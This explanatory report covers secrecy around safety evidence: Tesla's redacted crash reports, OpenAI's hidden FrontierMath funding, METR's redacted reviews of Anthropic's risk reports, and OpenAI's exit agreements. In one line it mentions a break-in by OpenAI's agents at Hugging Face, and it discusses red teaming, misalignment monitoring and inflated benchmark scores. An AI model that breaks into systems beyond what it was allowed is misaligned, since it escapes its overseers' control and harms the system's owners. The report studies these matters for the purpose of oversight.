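In June 2021 NHTSA had also begun to collect crash reports from the companies themselves, under a Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It requires reports from named manufacturers and operators, from Ford and Honda to small developers of driving software. Drivers, dealers and police forces do not have to report under it.

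The order treats driver assistance and automated driving differently. On the scale engineers use, a Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must supervise it throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, and NHTSA calls it an automated driving system. Despite its name, the FSD that Tesla sells to car owners is Level 2.

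| | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's products | Autopilot, and FSD in customers' cars | Robotaxis in Austin, Texas |
| Crashes to report within five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
| Crashes to report monthly | None | Property damage above $1,000, and some smaller damage |

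A company must report such a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash, so it can't leave one out because the driver took the wheel or the software disengaged just before impact. NHTSA also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on as engagement. A report that lists the system as engaged therefore doesn't prove that the software was steering at impact, let alone that it caused the crash.

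The five-day reporting period starts when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The company must update the report if it receives important new information, but it has no duty to look for any. If it fails to report on time, fully or truthfully, it can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

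### What Tesla blacks out

NHTSA decided in advance which answers a company may claim as confidential business information. For nearly every field on the form, the agency warns companies in its order that it will publish the answer and gives no assurance of privacy. It cites the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* ruling, and its warning follows the Department of Justice's advice to agencies that want to publish.

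The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the driving software, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which the maker designed the system), and the narrative, a written account of the crash. NHTSA tells companies to keep their claims narrow, and they must bracket the specific words in the narrative that they want hidden.

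| Information in a Tesla Level 2 report | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|
| Model, model year, city, state, month and type of road | Yes |
| Time of the crash, and the car's speed before it | Yes |
| Whether the system was engaged, and whether Tesla verified this | Yes |
| What evidence exists, such as video | Yes |
| Day of the crash, exact location, end of the vehicle's serial number | No, to protect privacy |
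| Software version | No, Tesla claims confidentiality |
| Whether the car was within its operational design domain | No, Tesla claims confidentiality |
| Narrative | No, Tesla claims confidentiality |

Tesla has hidden the narrative in 99.9 percent of its crash reports, according to Electrek's running investigation, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of theirs. The order's instruction to keep confidentiality claims narrow has had little effect on Tesla. One reason is that a properly filed claim keeps the information private until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it, a process described in the agency's public guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

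The missing fields matter more together than separately. Without the version, the public can't tell an Autopilot crash from an FSD crash, or see whether an update made some kind of crash rarer. Without the operational design domain field, the public can't see whether many crashes happened where the system was never meant to work, which would suggest that Tesla lets drivers switch it on there. The narrative is the only field that might tell a reader what the car did.

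### Matching a report to a death

Electrek found that the visible fields are often enough to identify a crash. It takes a fatal crash from a Tesla report, converts the time from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to local time, and compares it with the time police gave the local press. It also checks that the city, the vehicle and the fatal outcome agree, and that no other crash that month fits. Once it has a match, it sets out what Tesla told the government alongside what the public heard, and sends records requests to the police. Among other things, it asks whether they received the car's raw data or only Tesla's interpretation of it.

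A crash on Interstate 4 in Florida shows how this works. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre eastbound lane in Seminole County at about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, 2025. A truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, and the 43-year-old driver died. Florida was four hours behind UTC that night, so a matching report should give a time of roughly 1:25 a.m. and list a 2020 Model 3, a nearby city, October 2025 and a death. Electrek found such a report for Lake Mary, which is in Seminole County.

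The report told the public for the first time that the car's speed was 0 mph and that Tesla had verified that driver assistance was engaged. State troopers had been unable to say why the car was standing in a live lane, according to *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026). It might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver was no longer responding or because something broke. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and the narrative might show which was right.

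Twenty-five days later, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, at about 3 a.m. A pickup hit it from behind and its driver died. Tesla's report again gave a speed of 0 mph with driver assistance engaged. Two such crashes in a month could share a cause or be a coincidence, and outsiders can't even check whether the cars were running the same software.

One case served as a small test of the method. A Model Y crossed the median of a highway in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed Phillip Eastman, a 68-year-old school board member who was driving the other way. Electrek noticed the crash in the news and found no report of it in the federal data. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that the next monthly release contained one, with driver assistance verified as engaged. Electrek had picked out the crash before the record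 appeared, which makes a chance match less likely.

Other matches look weaker. Every news outlet said "a sedan" killed Leonidas Davis, a motorcyclist, in Moraine, Ohio, but the report Electrek matched to his death describes a Tesla Model X. Electrek could not have confirmed the vehicle from press coverage alone. For a crash near Pattonsburg, Missouri, Electrek describes the system as "reported" rather than "verified" engaged.

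### What the counts can show

Electrek listed nine matched fatal crashes on October 15, 2026. The public had not heard that driver assistance was involved in any of them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three on November 18.

Even Electrek's own list seems incomplete, since it omits a crash in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, that the site had matched in September. In July 2026 a Model 3 working as a rideshare car turned left across the path of a motorcycle, and the rider, his passenger and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla had filed this crash and three other fatal ones that month as "Verified Engaged". People who book a ride usually don't know whether software is helping to drive the car and have no way to refuse it.

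Electrek counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes, about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports. If both figures are right, all other companies together have reported about 700. Tesla's monthly total rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July, the highest so far. NHTSA had narrowed its reporting criteria a year earlier, so a looser rule can't explain the rise. Electrek still describes towing as a trigger for Level 2 reports, but under the current order towing alone no longer triggers one.

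The totals are weak evidence of whether Tesla's systems are more dangerous than others. Electrek itself points out that Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than other companies' customers. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage or the number of cars on the road, so it can't calculate crash rates. Companies also learn about crashes in different ways. Many Tesla reports are based on data the car transmitted, while some makers depend on owners to contact them.

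Suppose, with invented figures, that two makers' systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes a year. The maker whose cars send back crash data learns of 95, and the maker that waits for owners to call learns of 20. The company with the better data then looks almost five times as dangerous, although both had the same number of crashes. Publishing Tesla's narratives would help show how the crashes happen, but it wouldn't correct this distortion, because the narratives don't contain mileage either.

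### The *Washington Post*'s lawsuit

The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA under FOIA for records on the safety of cars with driver assistance, including the fields that Tesla had blacked out. Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions. It argued that rivals would normally have to spend a great deal to learn what it had learned while developing its systems. According to The Drive's summary of the argument, releasing the crash data would let rivals learn from work Tesla had paid for.

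On March 25, 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's software versions and narratives under Exemption 4, but had not justified withholding the operational design domain field or the information it had redacted from other manufacturers' reports. The judge wanted more information before deciding whether privacy protected the exact crash locations. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of records cases, sets out the reasoning.

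The judge considered how Tesla itself customarily treats the information, so it did not matter that other carmakers publish their narratives. The *Post* also noted that Tesla drivers can see individual pieces of the data on their phones or the car's touchscreen. The judge answered that this did not make the same data public once Tesla had compiled it and sent it to the government.

The judge then reasoned that Tesla could reasonably rely on NHTSA to grant its requests for confidentiality, because the agency had "routinely" done so, with few exceptions. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because each request that NHTSA grants strengthens the next one. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter sent to the agency that November, cites NHTSA's "long history of categorically treating this kind of information as confidential". NHTSA could probably avoid this problem when it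 next amends the order by adding the narrative to the fields it tells companies it will publish.

Despite *Argus Leader*, NHTSA also had to show harm, because of Congress's 2016 amendment. The judge read the amendment as requiring "genuine harm" to the company's economic or business interests that would discourage others from giving the government similar information. This restores much of the harm requirement that Justice Breyer had wanted to keep. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge accepted that releasing versions and narratives would cause competitive harm, but found that NHTSA had not shown this for the operational design domain field.

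Companies must file these crash reports or face fines, so the concern that publicity would discourage reporting mostly doesn't apply. But a company that expected its report to be published might write a vaguer narrative, which would make the report less useful to NHTSA.

### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

In May 2026 Tesla voluntarily gave up some of this secrecy by refiling its reports on all 17 of its robotaxi crashes in Austin without confidentiality claims on the narratives. Until then it had been the only operator of automated cars to redact every narrative, while Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed ones. Tesla had argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data came out, because competitors could use it to judge Tesla's progress.

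Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces the gist of each account. The crashes took place between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a Tesla employee or contractor, called a safety monitor, in the car. Sorted by what happened, they look like this:

| What happened, by Tesla's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The automated system drove into a stationary object | 5 |
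| A remote operator took over and drove into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road and touched the car | 1 |
| A tyre punctured on uneven pavement and then touched a kerb | 1 |

According to most of the accounts, the automated system wasn't at fault. In several, somebody drove into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light or stop sign. The crashes the system did cause were slow and mostly trivial, such as hitting a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into a street, or a pole behind the car. Both crashes under remote control began when the car got stuck and the safety monitor asked for help. In one, the remote operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and somebody suffered a minor injury. If remote operators count as part of Tesla's service, the service was responsible for seven of the 17 crashes. Tesla wrote all of these accounts, so they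 may reflect its own view of who was to blame.

The narratives make the claim of commercial harm harder to believe. They describe traffic in everyday language and contain little that would help a rival build a better system. Waymo and Zoox had been giving their competitors, including Tesla, the same kind of information all along. Secrecy may even have hurt Tesla, because for nearly a year the public could see how many crashes its robotaxis had but not that other drivers had caused about half of them.

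Tesla's claim of competitive harm has some basis. Seventeen low-speed collisions reveal less than thousands of Level 2 crashes, which a competitor could sort by software version to see where Tesla's system struggles. That argument is stronger for the version field than for the narratives, where it better justifies hiding a few technical phrases than whole accounts. Tesla may also have decided that the information had lost its value by the time it published. But its November 2025 letter also defends secrecy on the grounds that "nefarious actors" could use the information to "smear Tesla's brand". This is a fear of embarrassment, which Breyer thought should not count.

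Electrek accuses Tesla of choosing what to reveal based on how it makes the company look. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, Tesla released details suggesting that the driver had overridden the system. The 17 narratives raise the same suspicion because they mostly clear Tesla's software. A company that publishes only the cases that favor it gives readers a biased sample, even if every account is accurate.

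Tesla has kept redacting its Level 2 reports, including those on the four fatal crashes of July 2026. It has also claimed confidentiality for more than crash reports. In September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and asked how the company had certified that the car met federal safety standards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answer is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential business information. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle regulator approved a version of FSD in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

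### Who knew about the software

NHTSA can read the information Tesla redacts from its crash reports, and has used it. Reports filed under the order prompted the agency to investigate, in October 2024, whether FSD detects when poor visibility is impairing it and warns the driver in time. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency moved the investigation to a more thorough stage in March 2026.

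The notice that opened that stage revealed that Tesla had developed an update to the part of FSD that detects poor visibility, and had gone through nine incidents with the investigators. Until then, only Tesla and the agency had known this. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the incidents if the cars had had it (NHTSA, 2026), which suggests that it would not have helped in the other six. NHTSA knew much more than the public, but at the time it did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

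Police can examine the road and question survivors, but the record of what the software did is usually in the car or with Tesla. When 23-year-old Steven Alvarez died after his Model 3 left the road in Clute, Texas, police suggested a possible medical episode. Tesla reported that the car was travelling at 104 mph with driver assistance engaged, but Electrek could not find that speed in the public record. Some of the police forces may have known about the software and not mentioned it. Electrek has requested their files, which could show how often that happened.

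The families of people killed in these crashes may know even less, particularly if their relative was in another vehicle. Davis's family could not have learned from the news coverage that a Tesla was involved, let alone that its software was. Like defendants in cases where the use of facial recognition was hidden, families have no reason to ask for the data unless they already suspect that the software was on.

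The gap also affects the surviving driver. In Batavia, Illinois, a Model Y turned left into the path of a pickup and Maggie Espinosa, a passenger, died. The local prosecutor is reviewing the case. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged during the turn. The driver of a Level 2 car is legally responsible either way, but a court might well judge a driver who failed to correct the software differently from one who made the turn himself.

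Researchers can download every report but can't compare one version of FSD with another. They can count crashes at 0 mph on freeways, for example, but can't tell which cars had braked for no reason and which were waiting in a queue.

### Late reports

Even NHTSA learns about a crash only when Tesla reports it. The visibility investigation included a fatal crash on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began work on its update the next day, which may be a coincidence. If Tesla had reported the crash promptly, NHTSA could have started asking questions half a year earlier.

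In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025) estimates that the audit covers 2.6 million vehicles. The agency's letter the following month, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 120 reports with worrying delays, many of them filed several months or longer after the crash. The report numbers include long consecutive runs, which suggests that Tesla filed the reports in batches.

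NHTSA asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, since the reporting deadline depends on that date. For some reports, Tesla had given the source of its knowledge as "Internal Data Process Review", and the agency asked what this meant and which employees had been involved. Early information suggested that at least some of the delays occurred because faulty components in the cars had failed to transmit data. The agency also asked about system outages, and about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might never have passed on. Any crash Tesla didn't pass on would have no report in the public data for anyone to match, whereas late reports do eventually appear there.

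NHTSA reissued the request in October 2025, and Tesla sent an initial answer in November. In the accompanying letter, Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity" because they described how the company finds and investigates crashes, so the public may never learn why the reports were late. The investigation was still open in mid-October 2026, according to Electrek.

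### Settlements

Lawsuits can also bring out crash evidence. A family that sues can demand the video, the car's data and the software version, none of which Tesla has to publish in its reports. Much of this becomes public if the case goes to trial, but after a confidential settlement the family may know exactly what happened and be unable to tell anyone. Both sides can have good reasons to sign, since the company may value the silence and the family may need the money.

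It is unknown how often confidential settlements have kept evidence about Tesla's driver assistance from the public, and the confidentiality makes it hard to find out. NHTSA sought part of the answer in a September 2025 letter to Tesla. For each crash that Tesla had heard about from a customer and not reported, the agency asked about any related lawsuit, arbitration or mediation, including closed ones. A settlement doesn't release a company from its duty to report a crash to the regulator, but the report's narrative can still be blank, and the people who could supply the missing details may have agreed to keep them confidential.

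## OpenAI's hidden role in a mathematics benchmark, and the contracts of outside testers

Outsiders who test AI models often promise secrecy before they start, and the company that made the model usually has a lot of influence over the terms. One secrecy agreement kept the public from learning that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had paid for a mathematics test on which its own model then set a record.

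### FrontierMath, from commission to apology

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch stressed that the problems were new and unpublished, because a model may reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out.

Good problems are expensive, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

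More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. They signed NDAs that covered the problems themselves, and most believed that only Epoch would have the problems, according to a contractor's account summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

In November 2024 Epoch released the benchmark with a paper that did not mention OpenAI. Under the contract, Epoch could not publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch had asked for permission before the release, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before December 20, when it announced its o3 model. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not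 tell from this that OpenAI owned the problems or that it had most of the answers.

OpenAI's role in the benchmark came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder's identity or its access to the data.

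Epoch later acknowledged, however, that the contract had always allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company. It told only some of them.

| What stayed hidden | From whom | Why | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| That OpenAI was the funder | The public and the mathematicians | The contract required OpenAI's permission | December 20, 2024 |
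| That some AI company was paying | Many of the mathematicians | Epoch did not tell them, though it could have | By January 2025 |
| That OpenAI had most of the answers | The public and the mathematicians | The contract at first, by Besiroglu's account | January 2025 |
| The problems themselves | Everyone except Epoch, OpenAI and each problem's writer | NDAs and OpenAI's ownership | Most are still private |

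Besiroglu apologised. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent", he wrote, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch then promised to tell future contributors, before they agreed to take part, who was funding a benchmark and who would have access to the data. It also promised to publish the same information without being asked. To keep that second promise, Epoch would have to turn down any contract that lets a sponsor decide when the public learns its name. This already mattered, because OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems.

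### Was o3's score inflated?

One well-established harm is that the mathematicians agreed to the work without knowing about OpenAI's role, which might have changed their minds. Some people who would gladly help a research group measure AI would refuse to work for an AI company, or would ask it for more money. Nobody knows how many of the mathematicians would have refused.

OpenAI owned the FrontierMath exam, had most of the answers and ran the test on its own model, but the public thought the test was independent. None of OpenAI's competitors had the same access, so the comparison between 25 percent and 2 percent was less fair than it looked.

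Critics also suspected that the access had raised the score, which is much harder to show. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of staging the presentation to seem closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. The company had not answered Meyer's question about this when the article appeared. The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all.

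Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. An unwritten promise is hard to enforce, and this one did not cover the ways a company can benefit from a test without training on it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, each with a one-in-five chance of solving any of 250 problems. Their scores will differ by luck, and the best will typically be nearly 25 percent. If the company reports that score, it overstates the model's ability by almost five points, even though it never trained on the answers.

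Epoch's safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so it could not easily train on the answers or grade its own attempts. Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, but Epoch was still finishing it in January 2025, so it offered no protection when OpenAI announced the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

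Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems can detect only a large distortion. A model that truly solves a quarter of such problems would get between 7 and 18 right about 95 percent of the time. A model that solves 2 percent would almost never get more than 4, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But a model that solves 18 percent would get about 9, which is well within the first model's range.

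In April 2025 Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10 percent. The gap is weak evidence that the December score was inflated, because that result came from an earlier version of the model, possibly with much more computing power, and the set of problems had changed in between. Later models have scored far above 25 percent, but that doesn't show how o3 reached its December score. Inflation remains unproven, partly because the contract kept everyone outside the two organisations from knowing in December that there was anything to check.

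### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

Epoch at least had the right to test any model and publish the results. Most researchers use commercial models through ordinary accounts and have to accept the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards. But to test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help. The company may treat the test as real misuse and close the account, which may end the project. The researcher may also worry about a lawsuit.

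In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) They asked the large AI developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and not to suspend those people's accounts. The first promise is a legal safe harbour and the second a technical one. Software companies had already made similar legal promises to people who look for security holes.

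A criminal can also claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants. Their main complaint about the access programmes that some companies already ran was that the companies chose their own critics, which outside vetting would also prevent.

Since then, though, some of the most visible commitments have concerned evaluators whom the companies choose. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentions a White House accord in which Anthropic and the other signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also announced that it had begun giving one evaluator access similar to an employee's. These are substantial steps, but they don't help a graduate student who finds a fault nobody asked her to look for.

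### What METR may see and what it may publish

Chosen evaluators get access that no safe harbour would give them, including to unreleased models, internal documents and the staff who wrote them. In return they accept limits on what they publish, though these can be minor. When METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said that none of these omissions affected the conclusions. He thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public write-up that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

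METR has also reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The section concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

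Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence did.

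Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for eleven weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

| | Review of October 20 | Assessment of November 5 |
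|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | One internal risk report | Internal data, a private risk report and about fifteen interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto it or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October text but used it less. Eleven weeks inside a company produce a great deal of information that a rival could use, while a short critique of one report may contain little. So as evaluators get better access, they may well be able to publish a smaller share of their evidence, even if the company loosens its terms.

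Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

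The redactions matter because the published numbers support a wide range of conclusions. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no speedup, to 2.9. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of redacted evidence, so readers can't check that part of its reasoning.

METR's agreement at least allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers of its assessment know where evidence is missing and can trust it less for that reason. Epoch had no such right in November 2024, and readers of the first FrontierMath paper had no reason to be suspicious.

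### What confidential access has revealed

The best argument for these arrangements is that they have given the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

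The public sentence was not false, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and only someone who had read both could have pointed that out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at that point.

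Companies may also change their reports in response. In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier risk report. METR (2025) says that it asked for more evidence and that both the report and the review went through several revisions. An evaluator who compares the two drafts can judge the redactions, which outside readers cannot do.

METR has also criticised Anthropic despite having confidential access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had non-public material to help it judge this argument, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the argument. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

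### Who should see the evidence

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

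This argument is more serious than Tesla's case for hiding its crash narratives. A rival would learn almost nothing from a description of a car hitting a fence, but could gain a great deal from a working method for speeding up AI research. Disclosing such a method might also make the technology advance faster at companies that take less care. The argument is weaker for withholding results than for withholding methods. Anthropic's estimate that its research was going almost twice as fast doesn't reveal how to achieve that speed, yet the public version included only a statement that the figure was below two.

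*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She thinks outsiders will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Evaluators do not yet have settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so two competent evaluators could read the same data differently. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders see which evaluators do good work, and makes it harder for a company to pick a friendly one.

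Cotra adds that AI companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. McCandlish worries that rivals can also learn from these documents how to go faster. On many subjects, an evaluator could avoid this by publishing how a company monitors its models and withholding how it trains them. That is hardest for a study like METR's, because evidence that AI research is accelerating may also show how to accelerate it. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that METR itself did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation.

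An evaluator's independence is also fragile when its access depends on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The check never reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, and the public knows of it only because METR mentioned it.

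The arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15 is meant to be firmer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and desks, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can demand redactions only within categories set in advance. But it decides what falls into each category, so the limit depends on how narrowly it reads terms like "commercially sensitive". Letting an outside arbiter see disputed passages would make the limit more credible without making those passages public.

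Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but bank examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their questions. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could refuse individual requests during the November study. The company says it aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

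## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to report on AI companies

METR, an outside evaluator, can look inside Anthropic because Anthropic allows it. Employees see more than any outside evaluator and keep that knowledge after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the demand within a week of the first press report about it. Insiders can still have other reasons to stay silent, and the law protects only some of those who speak.

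### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's exit papers asked departing employees to give up legal claims against the company, keep its information confidential and accept a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Vox (2024), which obtained hundreds of pages of these documents, found that the company used employees' equity as leverage to get them to sign.

Like many start-ups, OpenAI paid much of its staff's expected compensation in equity, which vests over time. Employees generally assume that vested equity is theirs, like salary already paid. But OpenAI's separation letter told departing employees to sign the release, which bound them to lifelong silence, within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative refused. Another asked for two more weeks and was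 told that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then warned him that he would not be able to join future tender offers, the occasional events where a private company's staff can sell their equity. He might have kept his equity but had no way to sell it.

Most people signed OpenAI's exit agreements, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, risked nearly $2 million by not signing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

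OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after Vox's first story. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that let the company cancel all the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. He may have signed them without reading every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

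| Means of pressure | OpenAI's position by late May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested equity | It never had and never would |
| Non-disparagement clause in standard exit papers | Removed |
| Non-disparagement clauses that people had already signed | Released, unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other |
| Exclusion from share sales | Former staff had always been able to sell, and it did not expect that to change |

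Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI released a majority of its past employees from these clauses. The exception for mutual promises probably affected people who had negotiated their own terms and may have been among the more senior. OpenAI also kept confidentiality obligations in place, which is easier to defend because it has real secrets to protect.

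Some former staff have since criticized OpenAI openly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). Some might have spoken out anyway, but under the old terms they would have risked much more.

### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and asked companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

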